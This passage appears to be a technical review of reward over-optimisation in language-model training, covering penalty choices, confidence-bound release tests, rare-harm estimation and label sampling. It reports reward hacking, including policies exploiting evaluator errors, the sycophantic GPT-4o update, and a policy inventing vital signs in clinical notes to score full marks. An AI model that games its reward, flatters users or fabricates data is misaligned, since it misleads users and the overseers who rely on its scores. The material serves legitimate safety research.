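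Light-tailed errors are safer, but only if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if they are, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. They also give an example where the errors depend on the true reward and this result fails. The true reward is standard normal, and the evaluator makes errors only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. These errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then over a million times more likely to come from an error than from a true reward above 6. Selecting for higher and higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1.

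The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Writing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Over-optimisation still occurs in practice, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on the true reward.

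A calibrated reward never exceeds its highest fitted value, so it cannot have heavy-tailed overestimates. But even bounded errors can do serious damage under a KL penalty, as the earlier example with rare bad outputs showed.

### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty, which charges for the square of the change in each response's relative probability. Let $w = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. At the optimum,

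$$\log w = \frac{\hat r - c}{\beta} \;\;\text{(KL)}, \qquad w + \log w = \frac{\hat r - c}{\beta} \;\;\text{(chi-squared plus KL)},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A high reward therefore raises $w$ exponentially under the KL penalty and roughly linearly under the combined one.

In their example, the starting policy gives a common answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and a worthless filler answer the rest of the time. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer does not know which is which. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the evaluator may credit the wrong answer. The table shows the result.

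| $\beta$ | KL: share of overrated answer | KL: true reward | Combined: share of overrated answer | Combined: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

No method can reliably find the good rare answer from these data, but a cautious one can still choose the common answer. The combined penalty does this over a wide range of weights, though at $\beta = 0.2$ it is too cautious and does worse than KL.

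The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to the transport gap. Define $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2]$, and recall that calibration makes the residuals $\delta$ average zero under the starting policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|G(\pi)| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\right)\delta\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\delta^2]}.$$

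A developer can estimate the last factor from labels on the starting policy. In the three-response example with one shared parameter, it is 0.17. At $t = 1$ the calibrated average is 0.67 and $\chi^2$ is 0.50, so the true average must be at least $0.67 - 0.17 \times 0.70 = 0.55$. The true average is 0.59. At $t = 2$ the lower bound is 0.48, below the starting value of 0.51. Maximising the bound would stop training at about $t = 0.95$, close to the true peak at 1.04, though the closeness is partly luck.

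Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a similar bound for any evaluator whose scores have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward under the starting policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{evaluator gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If $\chi^2 = 1$, the evaluator's score must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement when $\rho = 0.9$, and by more than 0.87 when $\rho = 0.5$.

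Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models.

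What the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty on the choice of dose in each situation scored −74,800, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. Small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. A policy trained with a penalty on how often it reached each situation and took each action there scored −47,600. The two penalties are equivalent for single responses from a chatbot, but they would differ for agents that act over many turns. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

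### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

Huang and colleagues apply their penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their version, χPO, changes one function in DPO's objective. Its guarantee depends on the coverage of a single good policy,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

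which is 2 for the common answer in their example and 2,000 for either rare one. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $C$.

This guarantee assumes that the starting policy wrote the compared responses. Developers often use responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that doesn't need these probabilities. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. It then gives each response the lowest probability any of the policies assigns it, up to a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results.

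For instance, if one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the minimums are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. Ignoring the correction, these rescale to 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. Summing the minimums over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the response's minimum divided by its probability under that policy. PEPO accepts 65% of draws in this example, and it needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

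On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares responses, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped. With enough policies in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table gives the best win rates against the initial model. For these tests, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation of PEPO that combines the policies token by token.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
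|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The theory does not yet explain these results. The proof treats every response as a separate item with no shared features, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires an ensemble whose size grows with the logarithm of that number. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, the ensemble would need more than 7,500 policies, but the experiments avoided over-optimisation with two or three. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so it suits only the last stage of training.

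### When to add uncertainty instead

If developers will collect new labels during training, the usual theoretical advice is to favour uncertain responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. In their counterexample, people would compare B with C again. After 20 more comparisons, B's expected total would be about 6 wins in 21, and the estimate would no longer favour it.

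In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) turn this principle into a training method. In each round, the current policy and the previous one each write a response, and a person says which is better. The method then refits the reward, adds a bonus for uncertainty and computes the next policy. The total loss over $T$ rounds, relative to the best policy under the same penalty, grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the average loss per round approaches zero. This holds for KL and several other penalties, including chi-squared plus KL. The proof assumes that the true reward function is one of a finite set of candidates. Calculating the bonus can take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues propose a second method that doesn't use one.

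Suppose a tested response has an estimated reward of 0.60, give or take 0.05, and an untested one has 0.50, give or take 0.40. Under pessimism, the policy picks the tested response because its lower bound is higher (0.55 against 0.10), while under optimism it picks the untested one because its upper bound is higher (0.90 against 0.65).

If the untested response is worth 0.2 and labels reveal this after 20 trials, the total loss is 8. If it is worth 0.8, using it for the next 1,000 responses gains 200. Without new labels, however, an optimistic policy would keep using the response even if it were worth 0.2, and would lose 400 over 1,000 responses. Optimism is therefore right when true labels will correct mistakes and the losses are tolerable. If the data are fixed or a single failure would be serious, pessimism is right.

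New scores from the evaluator do not count as true labels. If the evaluator gives an unusual response too high a score, scoring it again will repeat the error, and a bonus for unusual responses will make the policy find such errors sooner. A developer with a labelling budget can use optimism to choose which responses people label and pessimism to choose which policy to release.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

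The assumption that the reward is correctly specified is least plausible for language models. Suppose D's true reward in the counterexample were −2, because its second feature helps only in combination with the first. D does not appear in any comparison, so the data, the estimate and the bound of 0.06 would all stay the same, and the pessimistic policy would still choose D. A confidence set accounts for uncertainty about a model's parameters but not for errors in its form. Reward models also usually learn their features during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then includes a term that does not vanish as the data grow.

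A valid confidence set is nearly as difficult. The theoretical margin includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. In Huang and colleagues' bound, this factor is $e^{2R}$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, or about 22,000 for $R = 5$. Offsetting it would take almost 500 million times as many comparisons. Developers therefore tune a much smaller margin by experiment, and lose the guarantee that the bound holds with a stated probability.

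Coverage is easiest to achieve when the target is a modest improvement that the starting policy already produces fairly often. If a better policy's choice of each token has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.01 from the starting policy's, independently of the other tokens, $C$ is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ for a response of 100 tokens and $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ for one of 1,000. Features can greatly reduce this requirement, as they did for D, but only by relying more heavily on the assumed form of the reward.

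## A lower confidence bound as a test before release

Before releasing a policy, the developer can compute a lower confidence bound on its average true reward and release it only if the bound exceeds the value of the policy already in use. This test requires a valid bound for only one finished policy, and the developer can collect new data to compute it, whereas pessimistic training requires a confidence set that stays valid for every policy the optimiser might choose.

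### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed such a test for reinforcement learning in general. Their user has records of past runs, called trajectories, and chooses a minimum performance $\rho$ and an error probability $\delta$. In the experiments, $\rho$ was the estimated performance of the initial policy and $\delta$ was 5%. The algorithm has four steps:

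1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy, using only the training set. Among policies that seem likely to pass the test, prefer the one with the highest predicted performance.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho$. Otherwise return "no solution found" and keep the old policy.

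The probability of returning a policy worse than $\rho$ is at most $\delta$. This error occurs only if the candidate's true performance is below $\rho$ but its bound is at least $\rho$. The bound then exceeds the true performance, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ for a valid bound. This argument holds for any search method that doesn't use the test set. If a developer tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, the error probability could reach $2\delta$.

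Even with the 95% guarantee, far more than 5% of released policies can be bad. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are just below the minimum and each has a 5% chance of passing, while the other ten are above it and each has a 50% chance. On average, 4.5 bad policies and five good ones pass, so nearly half of the released policies are bad.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound: a concentration inequality, Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and subtracts a wide margin. The t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. On samples from a skewed distribution, with a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality made no errors, so its margin was wider than necessary. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000.

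One experiment used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With 50 trajectories, no new policy passed the test based on the concentration inequality. With 900, improved policies passed, and with 5,000 all three bounds led to an optimal policy. When the researchers ran the method repeatedly, collecting new data with each policy that passed, the bootstrap version produced improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. An unsafe policy passed the bootstrap test in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and none passed on a small gridworld or on a marketing task built from a large company's data.

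With few trajectories, the search often found candidates that looked excellent on the training set and then failed the test. Because the test used separate data, this overfitting wasted data but did not cause bad releases. To reduce the waste, Thomas and colleagues mixed each candidate with the initial policy and chose the proportions by cross-validation. On Mountain Car, this cut the number of trajectories needed with the concentration inequality from 900 to 400.

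### Training on an estimate minus a variance penalty

The algorithm above keeps the search separate from the final bound. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, put a bound in the training objective instead. Their data are logs from a deployed system, such as a search engine, which record each input, the system's output, the probability of that output and the feedback. They use importance weights to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

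The estimate is noisy for a policy that favours rarely logged outputs, and a noisy estimate can be high by luck. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore choose the policy that maximises

$$\hat J_M(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{V(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\hat J_M$ is the importance-weighted average reward with each weight capped at $M$, $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and $n$ is the number of logged outputs. (They write it as a loss to minimise.)

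Their theorem gives a lower bound of this form that holds for all policies in a class at once, so the optimiser can search the class freely, but the margin is wide. For 95% confidence, the multiplier on $\sqrt{V/n}$ is about 9.8 even for a class with a single policy, compared with 1.645 for an ordinary one-sided bound, and it grows with the size of the class. In practice they chose $\lambda$ on validation data, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated probability.

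The penalty still helped. The researchers trained policies to assign topic labels to documents and other items, with only the number of mistakes as feedback. On the TMC dataset, the logging policy made 3.45 mistakes per item. Training without the penalty reduced this to 2.81, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.20. On the LYRL dataset, with the same optimiser, the penalty made almost no difference (0.918 mistakes per item with it and 0.921 without).

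An optimiser can also exploit the estimate itself. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a policy that never produces any of the logged outputs gets the best possible estimate, 0, with no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by shifting the rewards to run from 0 to 1, so that such a policy gets the worst possible estimate. Their follow-up, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, replaces the usual estimator because of what it calls a "severe problem".

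### The test with a calibrated evaluator

The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark showed that importance weights are too extreme to use for long texts, so a language model developer samples new responses from the candidate instead.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the calculation for combining many predictions with a few true measurements. Score $n$ fresh responses, label $m$ others, and write $\hat r_i$ for the calibrated rewards of the first group and $\delta_j$ for the residuals of the second. The 95% lower bound is

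$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \delta_j - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_{\hat r}^2}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma_{\delta}^2}{m}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\hat\sigma_\delta$ are the standard deviations of the calibrated rewards and the residuals. The first two terms are the residual-corrected estimate that Landesberg and Narayan also use. If the developer fixed the calibration curve before collecting these labels, the margin needs no separate term for uncertainty in the curve. An error in the curve changes the first average and the residuals by opposite amounts, so it cancels on average.

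In the three-response example at $t = 2$, training has made the padded response p common. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.51, so that is the minimum for release.

Of 10,000 fresh responses, about 9,237 score 1 and 763 score 0. Their average calibrated reward is $0.9237 \times 0.82 + 0.0763 \times 0.20 = 0.773$. The standard deviation is 0.165, so the standard error is $0.165/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0016$. The lower confidence bound from the scores alone is $0.773 - 1.645 \times 0.0016 = 0.770$, and the policy appears to pass easily.

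A typical sample of 200 further labelled responses contains 15 copies of b, 102 of g and 83 of p, with residuals of 0, +0.08 and −0.72 respectively. The average residual is $(102 \times 0.08 - 83 \times 0.72)/200 = -0.258$. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.39, so the standard error of the average is $0.39/\sqrt{200} = 0.0276$.

The corrected estimate is $0.773 - 0.258 = 0.515$. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.0276^2 + 0.0016^2} \approx 0.0276$, so the lower confidence bound is $0.515 - 1.645 \times 0.0276 \approx 0.47$. This is below 0.51, so the developer does not release the policy.

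The table repeats the calculation at other stages of training, using expected values.

| $t$ | Bound from 10,000 scores | Bound with 200 labels | True average | Decision with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Release |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.51 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Refuse |

The lower confidence bound from scores alone is highest for the worst policy. With labels, the policy at $t = 1$ would pass about 99% of repeated tests.

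A policy that fails the test may still be better than the starting policy. Before rounding, the true average at $t = 2$ is 0.513, a gain of 0.003. Even with unlimited scores, the developer would need about 35,000 labels for a 50% chance of certifying this gain. In practice, the minimum of 0.51 would also be an estimate, so a careful developer would label responses from both policies and require a positive lower bound on the gain.

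Over-optimisation also makes the evaluator less useful for measurement. At the starting policy, the variance of the residuals is only 23% of the variance of the true reward, so the evaluator's scores can replace about three quarters of the labels. At $t = 2$ the ratio is 98%, because most of the remaining variation is between g and p, which the evaluator scores alike. The 200 labels alone would then give almost the same bound.

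The calculation assumes the averages are normally distributed. The concentration inequality of Thomas and colleagues avoids this assumption, but with 200 labels and no evaluator it would subtract about 0.11 at $t = 1$, and the test would reject even that policy. The test would need around 330 labels to have a 50% chance of approving the policy.

### A valid bound on the evaluator's score

The margin covers sampling error in whatever the test measures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the design of Thomas and colleagues to language models. The method trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping a deliberately inflated estimate of cost under a limit. The policy passes a final test on held-out prompts only if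 an upper confidence bound on its average cost is under the same limit.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a policy that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects policies that break the limit. A separate experiment ran the method on a Llama model once at each of five cost limits, and it met all five. An earlier method without the inflated estimate or the final test missed the two strictest.

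In both the guarantee and these checks, "harm" means the cost model's score, and the policy was trained against that same cost model. The test therefore resembles the bound of 0.77 in the example, which is correct about the average score but wrong about the true reward. As some outside evidence, GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's less harmful than the earlier method's in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%. The proof also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, but users may learn to rephrase harmful requests.

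Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, state a general rule that predictions may guide a search without restriction, but the final certificate must rest on true evaluations. They prove that certificates then remain valid even if an adversary designs the predictor. They also construct a case in which a procedure that treats predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate with probability one. The rule allows some uses of predictions in a certificate, and the residual-corrected bound is consistent with its purpose because true labels measure the predictor's error on the candidate itself. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach to failure rates. It uses many judge scores and a small human-labelled set, and adjusts the passing threshold for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates.

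### Training on the bound

A developer who wants policies to pass might use the test's bound as the training reward. If the margin is computed from the evaluator's scores, this can strengthen the incentive to exploit the evaluator. In the example, the standard deviation of the calibrated rewards falls from 0.31 at the start to 0.16 at $t = 2$ and 0.08 at $t = 3$, because nearly every response now earns the top score. A penalty on this spread therefore favours more padding, as the average calibrated reward already does.

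A bound that includes labels is harder to exploit, but only if the labels have not been used in training. Once they have, the policy may have learned to do well on those prompts, or to avoid the kinds of response on which the labels revealed an error. In either case, the residuals no longer represent the policy's errors on other prompts. Developers can still train pessimistically, as Chittepu and colleagues do, if the final bound uses labels that were not used in training.

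### Choosing among many checkpoints

A training run saves many checkpoints, and testing all of them weakens the guarantee. Suppose ten checkpoints are each worth exactly 0.51 and each gets its own 200 labels. The chance that at least one passes a 5% test is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The highest-scoring checkpoint's estimate also tends to be too high. Ma and Zhao call this overestimate the selection tax and show that it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. With independent normal errors, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good candidates is overestimated by an average of 1.87 standard errors, more than the usual margin of 1.645.

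The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten checkpoints, each test allows a 0.5% error and subtracts 2.576 standard errors. The good policy at $t = 1$ would then pass about 90% of the time instead of 99%, and the ten tests would need 2,000 labels. Choosing one checkpoint using 50 labels for each, then testing only that one on 200 new labels, would need 700. Choosing by the evaluator's score would save the first 500 labels, but in the example it would select the policy at $t = 3$.

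*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses one data split to propose a minimum score for each candidate and a second to test these claims with Holm's procedure, which is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction. Holm's procedure compares the strongest result with $\delta/k$ for $k$ candidates, the next with $\delta/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails. Across 24 configurations and 11 benchmarks, the claimed minimum for the selected policy was valid in 96.4% of 500 trials. This minimum was 1.5 points higher than with a Bonferroni correction. The method certified no candidate in 2.4% of trials.

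A developer whose policy fails the test may train it a little longer and test again. After $k$ attempts, the chance of having approved at least one bad policy can be as high as $k\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, that chance can reach 50% after ten attempts. The 2015 paper gave the limit as $2\delta$, an error that Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”*.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Deploying the most heavily optimised policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate. The paper's method limits how much more likely any response can be under the new policy than under a trusted old one. It uses data from the old policy to set the limit so that the expected rate of violations stays within a chosen tolerance, and enforces the limit by rejecting some of the new policy's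 samples.

The three-response example shows why a limit can help. Suppose we sample from the policy at $t = 2$ and reject just enough copies of each response to keep its unnormalised probability within twice its starting probability. This accepts 68% of samples and rejects only copies of p. Among the accepted samples, the share of p falls from 42% to 15%, and the average true reward rises from 0.51 to 0.70. For long responses, however, the ratio between two policies' probabilities can be so extreme that a strict limit rejects almost every sample.

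### Rare severe harm

A policy's average score can rise while the policy becomes more dangerous. If one response in 1,000 causes severe harm and every such response scores 0, the average falls by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin in the worked test is about 45 times as large. A sample of 200 responses has only an 18% chance of containing at least one such response.

The quantile bounds of Shihab and colleagues give more information about bad outcomes than an average does, but even a bound on the worst 5% of scores can miss severe harm that occurs in one response in 1,000. Developers therefore need a separate limit on the rate of severe harm. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they must examine about 3,000 random responses and find no severe harm. For a limit of one in a million, they must examine about three million.

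Random sampling becomes impractical when harmful outputs are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which they appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often. It then uses importance weights to estimate how often the original model produces them. This works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original.

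*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation instead. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model shows a chosen harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But both methods need a definition of the harm in advance.

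### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests before release can miss a problem when they don't measure the relevant quality, as happened in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

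OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

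| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off, with concerns about tone and style |

The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the experts' subjective impressions. It released the model because the signals from users were positive, and later said this was the wrong decision.

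More users in the A/B test would have narrowed the confidence interval, but around the wrong quantity. Such tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings. The trial therefore came close to collecting more scores from the training evaluator. The experts' impressions were nearer to labels of the true reward, although they were few, informal and not aimed at sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how users' interactions change over time. Such changes would have been hard to measure in a short trial, even with a perfect statistical test.

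By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Qualitative evidence can now stop a release even when A/B tests look good. The company also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

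## Choosing which outputs to label before training: envelope sampling

Fresh labels collected before release can show that training exploited the evaluator, but by then the developer has already paid for the training run. Labels collected before training could prevent this if some of them cover the responses that training will make common. The starting policy may almost never produce those responses, so labeling its outputs will probably miss them. Dandapanthula and colleagues work out which responses to label instead.

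### A bound on the loss

Their protocol has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution $\rho$ over responses and label $n$ samples from it.
2. Use the labels to correct the judge's score $j$, which gives a calibrated reward $\hat r$.
3. Train the starting policy against $\hat r$.

The correction can be a calibration curve, a new set of grading instructions or a list of individual corrections. The theory assumes that training reaches the exact exponential tilt. Write $\pi_f \propto \pi_0\, e^{f/\beta}$ for the tilt on a reward $f$, and $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. The best policy by this measure is $\pi_r$, the tilt on the true reward. Training on $\hat r$ instead loses exactly

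$$J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{r_t}}(r - \hat r)\,dt, \qquad r_t = (1-t)\,\hat r + t\,r.$$

The formula contains variances because a constant error cancels in the tilt. The developer has labels from $\rho$ and not from the policies $\pi_{r_t}$. But if none of those policies writes any response more than $C$ times as often as $\rho$ does, each variance is at most $C$ times the variance under $\rho$. The integral of $1-t$ is one half, so

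$$J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_{\hat r}) \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(r - \hat r).$$

The variance measures how well the correction worked on the kind of responses the developer labelled. The coverage factor $C$ measures how much those responses can under-represent the trained policy's outputs. In the earlier example with rare bad outputs, training raised their share from 0.1% to 96%, so $C$ is about 957 if the labelled responses come from the starting policy.

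### Why the envelope gives the best coverage

The coverage factor depends on the true reward, which the developer does not know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that $r$ and $\hat r$ both belong to a known set of rewards, and choose $\rho$ to minimise the worst coverage factor over that set. The solution, called the envelope distribution, gives each response its highest probability under any tilt in the set, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

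Suppose there are three responses, and training will produce a policy that gives them probabilities of either 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 or 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their maximum probabilities across the two policies are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, 1.7, gives an envelope of roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Neither policy produces any response more than 1.7 times as often as the envelope does. If the developer labelled samples from the first policy and training led to the second, this factor would be 8, because the second response is 8 times as likely under the second policy. No sampling distribution $\rho$ has a worst-case factor below 1.7, because the largest ratio of the maxima to $\rho$ is at least the average ratio under $\rho$, which is the sum of the maxima.

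For the set of rewards, the researchers use those close to the judge's score. The difference from $j$ may have a standard deviation of at most $M$ under $\pi_j$, the policy trained against the uncorrected judge, and a range of at most $S$. A response becomes most probable when its own reward rises as far as these limits allow and all other rewards stay the same. This gives

$$\bar\pi(y) = \pi_j(y)\, w(\pi_j(y)), \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = \min\!\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\, S\right\}.$$

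The weight $w$ falls as $s$ rises, so the envelope is the judge-trained policy with extra weight on the responses that policy rarely produces.

A developer usually cannot check whether the true reward lies in this set. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that $M$ works well when it is close to the typical difference between the judge's score and the true reward under $\pi_j$, but estimating that difference also requires labels.

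### Sampling by rejection

To sample from the envelope, the developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge and then draws responses from it. The model's token probabilities give the probability $s$ of each whole response. The developer accepts the response with probability $e^{-S/\beta}\,w(s)$ and labels only accepted ones. When $S$ is the binding limit, this acceptance probability simplifies to

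$$\frac{1}{1 + s\,(e^{S/\beta} - 1)}.$$

If $S/\beta = 2$, for example, the developer accepts 24% of draws of a response with probability 0.5 and 94% of draws of a response with probability 0.01. Without the limit $S$, the envelope would be almost uniform over rare texts, and sampling from it would be impractical.

### Many rare bad outputs

The earlier example came from a model in which $K$ different bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1, share a small starting probability $\varepsilon$. The developer corrects the judge only on labelled outputs, so a single unlabelled bad output can remain attractive to the policy.

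In this example, $K = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the bad outputs have a score of 1. The table uses $M = 1$ and $S = 2$ for the envelope.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Expected labels to find all 100 bad outputs | Chance that one label falls on a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 519,000 | 0.1% |
| Judge-trained policy | 542 | 96% |
| Envelope | 524 | 99% |

For the same case, the paper's theorem guarantees that, with 95% probability, labelling 1,536 outputs sampled from the envelope finds every bad output, while labelling 71,000 sampled from the starting policy misses at least 12. Those 12 are enough for training to raise the share of bad outputs to 73%. The theorem also shows that every labelling distribution needs on the order of $K \log K$ labels, so the envelope is optimal up to a constant factor.

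These large counts come from correcting outputs one at a time. All the bad outputs have a score of 1 and the good output has a score of 0, so a calibration with unlimited labels would map 1 to −1 and 0 to 0, which is exactly the true reward. The judge's score therefore contains all the information that training needs, and the failure comes from too few labels at high scores. A calibration based on the score could correct all 100 bad outputs after seeing one of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the developer needs about 3,000 labels from the starting policy but only one from the judge-trained policy. (Isotonic regression would pool the two scores, and training would then leave the policy unchanged.)

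In theory, labels from the judge-trained policy can also be used to fit a score-based calibration. For a given prompt, the exact tilt preserves the average true reward at each score, so these labels estimate the same curve as labels from the original policy, with more precision at high scores.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses are harmless, but only for a limited training time, whereas Dandapanthula and colleagues assume much stronger optimisation. In the example, a heavier penalty keeps the share of bad outputs to 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.27% at $\beta = 1$, instead of 96%. A developer who trains briefly or with a heavy penalty may therefore do well enough by labelling outputs from the starting policy.

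### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

The main experiment used ACI-Bench, a set of transcribed conversations between doctors and patients. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote a clinical note for each transcript, and Qwen3-8B judged how complete the note was. The judge gave up to two points for each of nine elements, including vital signs such as blood pressure and heart rate. It gave points for vital signs even when the policy had invented them. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The policy trained against the judge wrote a note with six invented measurements, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18 points.

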